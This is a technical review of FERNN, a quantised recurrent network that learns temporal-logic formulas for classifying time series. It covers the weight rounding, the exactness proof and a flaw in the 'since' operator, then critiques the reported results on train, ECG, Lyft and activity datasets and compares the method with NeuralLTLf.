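A small network for the train might have two blocks. The first selects either "speed above 30" or "pressure above 2". Its output goes to both a "once" cell and a "historically" cell, and the second block selects one of their outputs. Ignoring negation, this network can represent four formulas. A network with $N$ two-way blocks can represent up to $2^N$ formulas, which is 1,024 for ten blocks and more than a million for twenty.

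The number of distinct formulas is usually smaller than $2^N$. "Once once p" means the same as "once p", and the setting of a block makes no difference if a later block discards its output. Fronda and Abbas propose a check for equivalent formulas as future work, so that training does not search among them. However, $2^N$ leaves out negation, and a two-way block has four settings if it can also choose −1.

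A designer who knows the data can restrict the candidates the blocks choose from, or add cells that training cannot change, such as one that keeps heart rate within a plausible range. A final choice block can select between parts of the network that represent formulas of different lengths.

A block is readable because it is restricted to a single non-zero entry. Suppose a block instead gave two candidates, p and q, weights of 0.5 each. If their margins were 3 and −1, the output would be 1, and if they were 1 and −3, it would be −1. In both cases p is true and q is false, but the outputs have opposite signs. No combination of "and", "or" and "not" applied to p and q can describe this block, because the sign of its output depends on the sizes of the margins as well as their signs.

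### Rounding to a single choice

Behind each block is a vector $W$ of ordinary real-valued weights. To turn it into a choice, Fronda and Abbas look for the vector $\alpha B$ closest to $W$, where $B$ is "one-hot", meaning that it has a single non-zero entry. They minimise the squared distance

$$J = \lVert W - \alpha B \rVert^2 = \lVert W \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\, W \cdot B + \alpha^2 \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

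The last factor, $\lVert B \rVert^2$, is 1 because the only non-zero entry of $B$ is 1 or −1. The first term does not depend on $B$. For any positive $\alpha$, the best $B$ is therefore the one that makes $W \cdot B$ largest. If the non-zero entry is in position $j$, then $W \cdot B$ is $W_j$ or $-W_j$. The best position is therefore the one with the largest absolute weight, and $B_j$ takes the sign of that weight.

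To find $\alpha$, set the derivative of $J$ to zero:

$$2\alpha - 2\,W \cdot B = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = W \cdot B = |W_j|.$$

The remaining error is $\lVert W \rVert^2 - W_j^2$, the sum of the squares of the weights that the block discards. For $W = (0.2, 0.7, -0.1)$, we get $B = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, so the error is $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$.

The method adapts one from *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016), which minimised the same distance but required every entry of $B$ to be 1 or −1. The best $B$ then consists of the signs of the weights, and $\alpha$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For the same $W$, this gives $B = (1, 1, -1)$ and $\alpha = 1/3$, with an error of about 0.21. Each weight needs only one bit of memory instead of 32, but no input can be dropped from the sum.

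The rule that Fronda and Abbas state differs slightly from the one derived above. They select the largest entry of $W$, not the entry with the largest absolute value. The two rules agree on $W = (0.2, 0.7, -0.1)$ but not on $W = (0.3, -0.9)$:

| Rule | $B$ | $\alpha$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest entry | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| largest absolute value | (0, −1) | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Selecting the largest entry is workable, but it does not minimise the stated distance. It also makes negation rare, because a block can yield −1 only if all its weights are negative.

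In that situation the paper's formula for $\alpha$ also fails. It gives $\alpha$ as both $W \cdot B$ and the largest entry of $W$, which are equal only if the largest entry is positive. For $W = (-0.1, -0.5)$, the stated rule gives $B = (-1, 0)$. If a program then set $\alpha$ to the largest entry, −0.1, $\alpha B$ would be $(0.1, 0)$. The block would pass on its first input unchanged, but a person who looked only at $B$ would write "not" in front of that input. Using the largest absolute value both to choose the entry and to set the scale factor avoids this.

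### A training step

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The network rounds the weights $W$ of every choice block to $\alpha B$.
2. It runs a signal through the cells and blocks using the rounded weights.
3. A loss function compares the result with the signal's label.
4. Gradients from this calculation update the real-valued weights $W$, along with the thresholds.

The labels are usually 1 for good behaviour and −1 for bad, because the ideal label, the signal's robustness under the correct formula, can't be computed without already knowing that formula. With these labels, the network applies tanh to its final output, which keeps the sign and limits the value to between −1 and 1. In their experiments, Fronda and Abbas used the mean absolute difference between this value and the label as the loss.

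With these labels, the loss is lower for correct verdicts, and lower still when their margins are large. An output of 0.1 for a signal labelled 1 is correct but has a loss of about 0.9, because tanh(0.1) is about 0.1. If a scale factor of 10 raised the output to 1, the loss would fall to 0.24. Training can therefore use the scale factors to enlarge small margins.

To see how a block can change its choice, suppose it has weights $W = (0.5, 0.45)$, its candidates have robustness −0.4 and 0.6, and the label is 1. The block chooses the first candidate and outputs $0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.2$, which has the wrong sign. The loss is 1.197, and its derivative with respect to the block's output is −0.961, so a higher output would lower the loss.

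The true derivative for the second weight is zero, because a small change to 0.45 leaves the first candidate in place. The straight-through estimator instead treats the block as an ordinary weighted sum. It multiplies −0.961 by each candidate's value, which gives gradients of 0.384 and −0.577. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become

$$W = (0.5 - 0.038,\; 0.45 + 0.058) = (0.462,\; 0.508).$$

The second weight is now larger, so the block switches to the second candidate. Its output becomes 0.305, which has the right sign, and the loss falls to 0.70.

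Fronda and Abbas began training with a learning rate of 0.003, so a block may need many updates in the same direction before its choice changes. Rastegari and colleagues note that, after training, a program can discard the real-valued weights and keep only the rounded ones.

The minima and maxima also affect how training adjusts the thresholds. For speeds of 22, 27, 29 and 24, the output of "historically, speed below 30" is the smallest margin, which is at the third step, and small changes to the other speeds make no difference. The gradient for the threshold therefore comes from one step, however long the signal is.

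The FERNN paper's main text and list of training steps include quantisation in every forward pass, so training evaluates the same rounded network that the formula describes. One figure caption, however, describes quantisation as applied after learning.

### Reading the finished network

To read the formula, a person starts at the output and follows the non-zero entry of each choice block back to the threshold statements. Take the small train network again, and suppose that training has produced these values:

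| Part | Learned values | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| statement about speed | $2 \times \text{speed} - 60$ | speed above 30 |
| first block (speed, pressure) | $W = (0.8, 0.3)$ | the statement about speed |
| second block ("once", "historically") | $W = (-0.5, 0.1)$ | not once |

Under the largest-absolute-value rule, the second block has $B = (-1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The formula is "not once speed above 30", or equivalently "historically, speed at most 30". The statement about pressure and the "historically" cell do not contribute to the formula, so the designer can delete them.

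For speeds of 22, 27, 29 and 24, the statement about speed gives −16, −6, −2 and −12. The first block multiplies these by 0.8, and the "once" cell keeps the largest value so far, which is −1.6 from the third step onwards. The second block multiplies by −0.5, so the final output is 0.8. The formula's true robustness is 1, because the highest speed was 1 below the limit. The difference comes from the factors 2, 0.8 and 0.5, whose product is 0.8.

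Fronda and Abbas rescaled their data to the range from 0 to 1 before training, so a learned threshold has to be converted back to the original units. The threshold is also a real number, and rounding it for print can change the formula. If the network's threshold is 0.4237 and the printed formula uses 0.42, the two can give different results for any signal with a value in between. The quantised weights fix the structure of the formula, but the formula is exact only if its thresholds keep the network's full precision.

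### In what sense is the formula exact?

The formula and the network give the same verdict on every signal, as long as the network's output is not exactly zero. This is because the scale factors are positive, and no operation in the cells lets a positive factor change the sign of a result.

The proof goes through the network one cell at a time. Suppose that two values $p'$ and $q'$ in the network have the same signs as the true robustness values $p$ and $q$. Then:

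- $-p'$ has the same sign as $-p$.
- $\min(p', q')$ is positive exactly when both values are positive, so it has the same sign as $\min(p, q)$.
- $\max(p', q')$ is positive exactly when at least one value is positive, so it has the same sign as $\max(p, q)$.
- $\alpha p'$ has the same sign as $p'$ for any positive $\alpha$.

The threshold statements start with the right signs. A temporal cell applies only minima and maxima to its inputs and its previous output, so if its previous output had the right sign, the new one does too. The argument therefore holds for signals of any length and for every network of this design, whatever weights training produces. It would fail if the cell used addition, because rescaling one number can change the sign of a sum. For example, the sum of 2 and −1 is positive, but multiplying the second number by 3 makes the sum negative.

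The size of the output is less reliable than its sign. In the train network the factors simply multiplied together, and dividing by 0.8 would recover the true robustness. That is impossible in general when an "and" or "or" joins branches with different factors. Suppose an "and" cell receives p multiplied by 3 and q multiplied by 0.1, and compare two signals:

| Signal | p | q | True robustness | Network's output |
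|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2 | min(6, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | min(12, 0.3) = 0.3 |

Both signals satisfy the formula and the network accepts both, but it gives A the higher score even though B satisfies the formula by a larger margin. Finding the margin requires evaluating the formula itself, without the scale factors. Fronda and Abbas state in a caption that a block's output equals one of its inputs exactly, which is true only if $\alpha$ is 1.

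In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) use "soundness" for the link between the sign of a formula's robustness and its truth. Soundness does not cover a robustness of exactly zero. In FERNN, for example, a threshold statement with a value of exactly 0 counts as true and its negation as false, but the negation's value is also 0.

Chevallier and colleagues work in the opposite direction from FERNN. They start with a formula and train a signal, such as a robot's path, to satisfy it. To obtain useful gradients everywhere, they replace the maximum with the smooth function

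$$\gamma \ln\!\left(e^{a/\gamma} + e^{b/\gamma}\right),$$

which approaches $\max(a, b)$ as the positive number $\gamma$ shrinks to 0. Smoothing can change a sign. With $\gamma = 1$ and both inputs at −0.1, the result is 0.59, although both statements are false. Their soundness theorem therefore concerns the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 0. FERNN keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum, so its signs are right without taking a limit.

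FERNN's cells also avoid the fading that made the leaky memory cell inexact. A minimum or maximum copies one of its inputs without rounding, so a "historically" cell can store a value for any number of steps. Multiplying a number by a positive scale factor may round it, but preserves its sign unless the result is so small that the computer stores it as 0.

The signs of the temporal cells' memories partition the hidden states exactly. Each memory is either positive or negative, and its next sign depends only on its present sign and the signs of the cell's inputs. For the same input signs, every point in a region therefore moves to the same next region, a condition that partitions of ordinary networks usually fail to meet. If no value is exactly zero, a FERNN with $k$ temporal cells behaves like a finite automaton with at most $2^k$ states, whose input symbols record which threshold statements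 hold. The train network's formula needs only two states, "limit kept so far" and "limit broken".

### What the "since" cell computes

The sign argument shows that the network agrees with the operations in its cells. The formula is correct only if each operator's name matches the operation in its cell, and the name "since" does not.

Fronda and Abbas define "p since q" as true now if q held at some step and p has held from that step up to, but not including, the present. The cell computes $\min(p_t, \max(r_{t-1}, q_t))$, which is positive only if p holds now. Suppose the driver brakes at the first step, with a pressure of 5 bar and a speed of 31. Then "pressure above 2" has a margin of 3 and "speed below 30" has a margin of −1. Their definition makes "speed below 30 since pressure above 2" true, because there is no earlier step at which the speed had to be below 30. But the cell outputs min(−1,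 3) = −1, which means false.

The usual definition of "since" differs from both. As Ulus states it, p must hold at every step after the one where q held, including the present. An appendix to the FERNN paper writes the formula this way, but the derivation that follows also requires p to hold at the step where q held. The three versions give different answers on short sequences:

| Sequence | Written definition | Usual definition | FERNN cell |
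|---|---|---|---|
| q without p | true | true | false |
| p and q together, then neither | true | false | false |
| q without p, then p without q | false | true | false |

The cell requires p to hold at every step from the one where q held through the present. It therefore computes "p and (p since q)" under the written definition and "p since (p and q)" under the usual one. Whenever the cell accepts, "p since q" is true under both definitions, so its only mistakes are false rejections. A negation elsewhere in the formula would turn these into false acceptances.

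The difference from the usual operator comes down to the position of a bracket. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) gives the standard one-step law, in which "p since q" holds if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held one step earlier. In terms of robustness, the standard operator and the FERNN cell are

$$\max(q_t,\, \min(p_t, r_{t-1})) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(p_t,\, \max(q_t, r_{t-1})).$$

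The cell computes a legitimate operator, but calling it "until" is a mistake, because Chevallier and colleagues define "until" as the mirror image of that operator. Their "until" requires the first statement to hold up to and including the moment when the second does.

The mismatch also limits which formulas the network can represent. Under the written definition, "p since p" holds if p holds now or held one step earlier, but the cell computes only "p". No other arrangement of FERNN's untimed cells can express the written meaning, because feeding the same input twice in a row never changes the sign of any cell's output. Such a network must classify the sequences 10 and 100 the same way, so it cannot express "a 1 in the last two steps". Fronda and Abbas's claim that their cells can implement any formula is therefore too broad for the untimed cells. Ulus notes that a logic whose operators all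 include the present step needs "previously" as a separate operator. FERNN has no cell for this, though a version that learns time intervals can refer to particular earlier steps.

A designer can easily correct the naming error by replacing the cell with $\max(q_t, \min(p_t, r_{t-1}))$, which computes the usual "since", or by keeping the cell and writing "p since (p and q)" whenever a choice block selects it. Either change makes the reading exact again. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, could catch such mistakes. Chevallier and colleagues used one called Isabelle to define their operators, prove that the signs of the robustness values match the logic, and generate their code from the same definitions. A similar proof for FERNN would have to cover only its short table of operators, and it would apply to every network built from them.

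## How well do the formulas from quantised recurrent networks classify real data?

FERNN's formulas classify well when one threshold on one signal separates the two classes, but on harder data most do no better than guessing. The evidence comes from a single set of experiments, in which Fronda and Abbas trained FERNNs on four datasets and compared the formulas with those from two earlier methods that search for formulas without a neural network.

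### The datasets

| Dataset | Signals | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train cruise control | speed | 1,000 runs with working brakes | 1,000 runs with the brakes disabled |
| Lyft trajectories | a car's x and y position, and the change in each per step | recorded trajectories | recorded trajectories moved to a random place |
| ECG | heart rate and its change per step | 131 traces of normal rhythm | 133 traces of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm |
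| Human activity | variation in a phone's acceleration | 50 traces of movement, such as walking | 50 traces of rest, such as sitting |

Only the ECG and activity data consist entirely of real measurements. The train data come from a simulation. Fronda and Abbas made the artificial Lyft trajectories by adding a random number between −20 and 20 to all the x values of a real trajectory, and doing the same for y. They do not state how many Lyft trajectories they used.

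The paper uses 80% of each dataset for training and the other 20% for testing. That leaves 400 test traces for the train but only 20 for human activity, where each mistake changes the misclassification rate (MCR) by 0.05. A formula that is wrong on 14% of all traces would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 20 correctly. The ECG split should leave 53 test traces, but the rates the paper gives to three decimals (0.034, 0.069, 0.103 and 0.466) match 2, 4, 6 and 27 errors out of 58.

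The classes in all four datasets are about equal in size, so a formula that gives every trace the same label has an MCR of about 0.5, which is chance level.

For each dataset, Fronda and Abbas trained five networks, one for each formula length from 2 to 6. Length is the number of threshold statements and operators, so "always, speed below 30" has length 2. Their printed formulas show that negations are not counted. Training ran for up to 5,000 passes through the data.

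### Two methods without a network

The enumerative method comes from *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2019). It goes through formula structures from shortest to longest, with the thresholds left blank, and tries threshold values for each structure until the MCR is low enough. To avoid testing the same formula twice, it computes each structure's robustness on a few random traces with random thresholds, and skips any structure whose values are identical to those of an earlier one.

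The lattice method in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (Kong, Jones and colleagues, 2014) searches only formulas about cause and effect, such as "if the speed stays above 25 early on, it stays below 35 later". A partial order on these formulas guides the search.

Fronda and Abbas let both search methods stop at the first formula with an MCR below 0.2, while a FERNN could keep improving. A search could therefore stop at a formula with an MCR of 0.19 without looking for one with 0.05, so the comparison of error rates favours FERNN.

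### The best formulas

Even so, the enumerative method did as well as FERNN or slightly better on every dataset:

| Dataset | FERNN's best formula | MCR | Enumerative formula | MCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | always, speed at most 39.8 | 0.03 | always, speed below 34.3 | 0.03 |
| Human activity | always, signal above −0.81 | 0.00 | always, signal above −0.65 | 0.00 |
| ECG | always, change in heart rate above −3.78 | 0.10 | always, change in heart rate below 5.80 | 0.07 |
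| Lyft | eventually, y at least −1.4 | 0.30 | eventually, y below 1.5 | 0.30 |

All eight formulas have length 2. The train and activity data are weak tests of whether a network can learn a formula's structure, because one threshold was already known to be enough to classify them. Mohammadinejad and colleagues found their train formula after enumerating only five candidates, and their activity formula made no errors on ten test traces.

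The lattice method did much worse on the ECG data. Its formula there was "if the heart rate stays above 120 in the first half, it stays below 87 in the second". An "if" statement is true whenever its condition fails, so this formula accepts any trace in which the heart rate is 120 or lower at some point in the first half, whatever the rhythm. The method's MCR on the Lyft data was 0.50.

Training a FERNN was slow. With the full 5,000 passes, runtimes ranged from 155 to 470 for human activity, 177 to 973 for ECG, 843 to 2,880 for the train and 1,064 to 5,985 for Lyft. The paper gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report about 22 seconds for human activity and 32 for the train, on different hardware and with a tenth as many train simulations. In Fronda and Abbas's own comparison, FERNN was slower than both search methods on human activity and the train,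 and faster on ECG and Lyft. The enumerative method timed out on Lyft at every length above 2.

Some of FERNN's speed came from stopping training once the loss had not fallen for 50 passes. Early stopping shortened the ECG run at length 3 from 470 to 7, and the MCR stayed at 0.47. On Lyft at length 2, it ended training after 14 with an MCR of 0.50, whereas the full run reached 0.30.

### Why longer formulas did worse

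On the ECG data, the MCR rose from 0.10 at formula length 2 to 0.47 at every length from 3 to 6, even though a longer formula should be able to do at least as well as a shorter one. A network for longer formulas can match a shorter formula by repeating an operator, as in "always, always p".

The formula of length 6 shows what went wrong:

$$\neg\big(\text{eventually } hr \le 571.061 \;\wedge\; \text{eventually eventually } hr \ge -25.751\big).$$

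Fronda and Abbas read the formula as a requirement that the heart rate $hr$ stay between −25 and 571 beats per minute, and call the result useless. As printed, however, the formula rejects every trace, because every real trace has a heart rate below 571 at some step and above −26 at some step, which makes the part in brackets always true. An MCR of 0.466 is then the share of normal traces in the test set, 27 out of 58.

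Fronda and Abbas attribute the failures to bounds that were too loose and to local minima, which are settings where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Their loss function probably contributes. Suppose a network gives the same output $c$, between −1 and 1, for every trace, and half the traces have the label 1 and half −1. The mean absolute error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c) = 1,$$

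whatever $c$ is. The positive and negative examples pull in opposite directions and cancel, so training has no reason to move $c$ either way.

The tanh on the final output makes it harder for training to correct the threshold of 571 beats per minute. After the signals are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this threshold lies far outside their range and produces large margins. At a margin of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so the gradients that could bring the threshold back are very small.

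### What quantisation costs

To measure how quantisation affects classification, Fronda and Abbas trained a second version of every network with ordinary real-valued weights in the choice blocks. These networks mix their candidates, so nobody can read a formula from them, but their MCR shows how well the same cells can classify without quantisation.

The two versions had the same MCR at every length on human activity and on the train with labels of 1 and −1, but not on the other two datasets. The "continuous" labels in the table replace 1 and −1 with robustness values under a known formula.

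| Data | Choice weights | Length 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | quantised | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ECG | real-valued | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| ECG, continuous labels | quantised | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ECG, continuous labels | real-valued | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Lyft | quantised | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
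| Lyft | real-valued | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The real-valued network did better than the quantised one in nine of the ten ECG comparisons, usually by about 0.4. At length 4, the quantised network misclassified 27 of the 58 test traces and the real-valued network misclassified about 3.

Fronda and Abbas write in an appendix that these experiments show "minimal performance loss". They are more accurate in the caption of their table, where they write that unquantised networks generally perform better and limit the word "minimal" to the train and activity data, the two datasets where a single threshold is enough.

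The individual figures are noisy, because the paper reports one result for each setting and no spread over repeated runs. The real-valued ECG network at length 3 misclassified 78% of the traces, so reversing all its answers would have given an MCR of 0.22. Networks without quantisation evidently also fail to train sometimes.

There are two possible reasons for the lower accuracy. A mixture of candidates may classify better than any single readable formula, or training with rounded weights may fail to find good formulas that exist. On the ECG data, failed training explains most of the gap. The quantised networks could represent the enumerative formula, which has length 2 and made 4 errors out of 58, only one more than the real-valued networks of lengths 2, 4 and 5.

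### The Lyft formula that training missed

The Lyft signals contain enough information to separate real trajectories from artificial ones, although Fronda and Abbas suspect they don't. Their real-valued network of length 5 had a misclassification rate (MCR) of only 0.07. Their two best Lyft formulas can also be combined into one that does much better than either.

The x and y values are measured from the car's starting position, so a real trajectory begins near y = 0, while an artificial one begins anywhere from about −20 to 20. "Eventually, y at least −1.4" rejects cars that stay below −1.4 throughout, which catches many of the trajectories moved in the negative direction. "Eventually, y below 1.5" catches many of those moved in the positive direction, so each formula misses the artificial trajectories that the other catches.

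Now join them with "and". A formula that accepts everything has an MCR of 0.5. FERNN's formula lowers this by 0.198, to 0.302, and the enumerative one lowers it by 0.204, to 0.296. No trajectory can stay below −1.4 and also stay above 1.5, so the two formulas never reject the same one, and the reductions add up:

$$0.5 - 0.198 - 0.204 = 0.098.$$

This assumes that both rates come from the same test set and that half of it is artificial. The combined formula has length 5. FERNN's network for that length can represent two temporal statements joined by "and", because one of its ECG formulas has that form. After 5,000 passes, the quantised network of length 5 still had an MCR of 0.50.

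Fronda and Abbas added the change in position per step as two extra signals. These cannot help, because adding the same number to every x value leaves the differences between them unchanged.

### Continuous labels

Fronda and Abbas also trained networks on robustness values, because these carry more information than the labels 1 and −1. They computed the values from formulas found by the enumerative method, and they treat this as a test with noisy labels.

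On the train data, FERNN learned nearly the same formula that produced the labels. The labels came from "always, speed below 34.3", and FERNN learned "always, speed at most 34.2". Its misclassification rate was 0.033, compared with 0.030.

On the ECG data the best formula had an MCR of 0.103 and looks complicated:

$$\neg\big((\text{eventually } hr \ge 19.7)\ \text{until}\ (hr_{\text{diff}} \le -4.8)\big).$$

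The heart rate of a living patient is practically always above 19.7, so the part before "until" is always true and adds nothing. The formula therefore reduces to "the change in heart rate, $hr_{\text{diff}}$, is always above −4.8", which is close to the formula of length 2 that FERNN had learned from ordinary labels. At length 2, continuous labels worsened the MCR from 0.10 to 0.50.

### Training without "since"

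FERNN seldom chose the "since" operator, so Fronda and Abbas removed it and trained the networks of lengths 3 to 6 again. Training was faster in 22 of 24 cases. The MCR stayed the same in 16 cases, fell in five and rose in three.

The three increases were large and all on the train data, where the MCR rose from about 0.03 to 0.50. The smaller networks could still represent "always, speed below 34", the formula that the larger networks had found, because it does not use "since". But removing "since" changed the course of training enough that the smaller networks did not find the formula.

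Fronda and Abbas single out one improvement. With continuous ECG labels and length 5, the MCR fell from 0.47 to 0.034, which is 2 errors out of 58. They print the formula as

$$\neg\big(\text{always } \neg(hr_{\text{diff}} \ge -71.33) \;\wedge\; \text{always } hr_{\text{diff}} \le 5.40\big).$$

This formula cannot have produced the score. Its first part requires the heart rate to fall by more than 71 beats per minute at every step, which no real trace does. The part in brackets is therefore always false, so the whole formula accepts every trace and its MCR would be about 0.5. The formula "the change in heart rate is always between −71.33 and 5.40" would fit the score, but getting to it requires both removing the outer "not" and reversing the first inequality.

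### A free choice of length

In another experiment, a final choice block selected among subnetworks for formulas of different lengths, up to 6. In five of six cases FERNN chose a formula of length 2 or 3, which Fronda and Abbas count as an advantage. But a short formula is useful only if its threshold helps separate the classes. For ECG, FERNN chose "eventually, change in heart rate at most 71", which accepts nearly every trace and had a reported MCR of 0.47. The network could have represented the earlier formula of length 2, which had an MCR of 0.10.

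For human activity the choice had length 6 and an MCR of 0:

$$\big(\neg(x \ge -0.4)\ \text{until}\ \neg(x \le 1.6)\big) \;\vee\; \big(\text{always } x \ge -0.8\big).$$

The second half nearly repeats FERNN's formula of length 2, which already classified every test trace correctly.

The train formulas printed for this experiment are inconsistent with their reported scores. The formula from ordinary labels is "always, speed at least 39.8", with a reported MCR of 0.03. But a normal train cruises at about 25 metres per second, so this formula would reject every normal trace and have an MCR of at least 0.5. The same is true of the formula from continuous labels, "always, speed at least 34.2". Changing "at least" to "at most" in both formulas makes them agree with the earlier results.

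A transcription error could easily cause this. If the network's threshold statement is $-v + 39.8 \ge 0$, the speed $v$ is at most 39.8, but someone who divides by −1 and forgets to reverse the inequality will write $v \ge 39.8$. Mohammadinejad and colleagues seem to have made a similar mistake, because they print their train formula as "always, speed above 34.2579", although their normal traces stay below that value. The proof that a FERNN matches its formula does not protect against copying errors, but running the printed formula on the test set would reveal them.

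### Learning time intervals

The results so far concern operators that cover the whole signal. Quantised weights can also select which steps an operator covers, as in "once, between one and three steps ago". For "once", the cell receives the robustness values $r_0, \dots, r_T$ from a window of steps and computes

$$\max(w_0 r_0,\; w_1 r_1,\; \dots,\; w_T r_T).$$

Training rounds each weight to 1, which includes the step, or to a large negative number $-M$, which excludes it from the maximum. "Historically" uses a minimum instead, with weights of 1 or $+M$. The one-hot rule from the choice blocks must be changed here because an interval usually contains several steps, each of which needs a weight of 1.

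The robustness values must not be negative, since multiplying a negative value by $-M$ would make it the largest of all. Fronda and Abbas say that they process the values beforehand to prevent this, but not how, and the method matters. Suppose the values at three steps are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, that $M$ is 100, and that "historically" should ignore the middle step. Replacing the negative value with 0 does not work, because 100 × 0 is still 0 and the minimum becomes 0. Adding 1 to every value gives

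$$\min(1.3,\; 100 \times 0.8,\; 1.1) = 1.1,$$

and subtracting 1 again leaves 0.1, the correct robustness over the two remaining steps.

Each step has its own weight, so the selected steps may have gaps between them. Fronda and Abbas give the example of a statement that held at least once within the last step or between five and seven steps ago. Ordinary intervals can express the same thing with two "once" statements joined by "or", so gaps shorten formulas but don't let them express anything new. Gaps also enlarge the search, since a window of 11 steps has 66 unbroken intervals but 2,047 non-empty selections of steps.

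Fronda and Abbas describe FERNN as the only method that can learn such gaps. *TLINet* (2024), a later network for learning temporal-logic formulas, also uses binary vectors for time. But according to *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026), TLINet's vector has a 1 at every step between a start and an end, which rules out gaps.

The only reported test of learned intervals used artificial data in which the right answer had no gap. Positive traces had values from 0.5 to 1 between times 1 and 3, then dropped below 0.5 until time 6. Negative traces stayed below 0.5 throughout. Fronda and Abbas fixed the operator as "historically", so the network had to learn only the threshold and the interval. The network learned "historically, between 1 and 3, x at least 0.42", with an MCR of 0.08.

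A threshold of 0.5 would have separated the classes perfectly, but 0.42 lets in negative traces that stay just above 0.42. The interval must also end just before 3, although the printed formula includes 3, because the positive traces have dropped by then. The test shows that a FERNN can find an approximate interval when given the operator. It provides no evidence about intervals with gaps, or about learning an interval and a formula's structure together.

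### Later comparisons

Fronda and Abbas published the journal version in November 2022 and made their code and data available, but there seems to be no independent replication. Fan and Kong's *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining* reviews 14 papers published since 2020 on learning such formulas from data, but does not include FERNN.

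## What other ways are there to make a temporal-logic network discrete?

During training, FERNN rounds the weights that determine its operators in every forward pass. Other temporal-logic networks round their activations or use gates that gradually settle to on or off, and some become discrete only after training. These choices determine whether the extracted formula describes the trained network or only a rounded copy of it.

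### Rounding the activations

Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, built a recurrent network called NeuralLTLf for sequences of true and false values. It reads each sequence backwards, because a future-time operator such as "until" depends on what comes later. The network consists of filters, each of which computes

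$$y_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_j P_j\, x_{j,t} + \sum_j M_j\, x_{j,t+1} + Q\, y_{t+1} + b\Big).$$

The inputs $x_{j,t}$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and $y_{t+1}$ is the filter's output one step later. Training adjusts the weights $P$, $M$ and $Q$, the constant $b$, and the values that stand in for the missing step after the last one. A second layer of filters can take the first layer's outputs as its inputs, which nests one operator inside another.

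For "p until q", the filter has weights of 1 for p, 2 for q and 1 for its own next output, and $b$ is −1.5. If $\sigma$ is a step function that gives 1 for any sum of at least 0, the filter works as follows:

| p now | q now | "p until q" one step later | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
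| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The weight of 2 means that q alone is enough. Without q, the filter needs both p now and "p until q" at the next step. The value after the last step is 0, so q has to occur at some point. Changing that value to 1 gives "weak until", which also holds if p stays true to the end.

A step function has no useful gradient, so Walke and colleagues train with a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and make it steeper as training goes on. The steepness $\beta$ also affects the filter's memory. While p is true and q is false, the "until" filter computes $y_t = \sigma(y_{t+1} - 0.5)$. With $\beta = 1$, an output of 1 becomes 0.62, 0.53 and 0.51 over the next three updates, while an output of 0 becomes 0.38, 0.47 and 0.49. Both approach 0.5, so a later layer receives nearly the same value whether or not q occurred. With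 $\beta = 10$, the two outputs stay near 0.993 and 0.007. The filter has two stable values only when $\beta$ is above 4, and it then latches like the tanh cell described earlier.

Walke and colleagues raised $\beta$ by 0.01 after each pass through the data, for up to 3,000 passes. By the end, replacing the sigmoid with a step function changes few outputs, but it may still change some.

### From a truth table to a formula

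After the replacement, a program builds each filter's truth table by trying every combination of the values the filter depends on. For a filter with $n$ inputs, these are the inputs' current values, their values one step later and the filter's own next output, so the table has $2^{2n+1}$ rows. The "until" filter has two inputs, so its table has 32 rows, 20 of which give an output of 1.

The program turns each table into a formula of the form "A until B". Every row with an output of 1 becomes a clause listing which inputs are true and which are false. If the filter's next output is 0 in that row, the clause goes into B, because the filter is on regardless of the future. If the next output is 1, the clause goes into A. For the "until" filter, B simplifies to q and A to "p or q", and "(p or q) until q" means the same as "p until q".

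This translation requires $Q$ to be zero or positive, and the program replaces any negative $Q$ with 0. A filter with $Q = -1$, $b = 0.5$ and no other inputs would reverse its output at every step. Its output would therefore indicate whether the number of remaining steps is odd or even, which no formula of this logic can express.

The published procedure is wrong at the last step of a sequence. If input p is false one step later, the procedure writes "next, not p", which means that a next step exists and p is false there. This clause is false at the last step because no next step exists, but the filter may receive a 0 in place of the missing value and treat p as false. The clause should be "not next p", which is true at the last step. The experiments avoided the problem because Walke and colleagues removed "next" from the formulas the network could learn.

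The extracted formulas were usually far too long to read at first. The formula for a filter in a later layer contains the formulas of earlier filters, so the lengths multiply, and the average size was 3,278,367. Espresso, a program for minimising logical expressions, reduced the average to 650. Spot, a library for temporal logic, then reduced it to 17. A few enormous formulas dominate these averages. When the reduction is calculated for each formula and then averaged, Espresso removed 91% of the length and Spot removed 51% of what remained.

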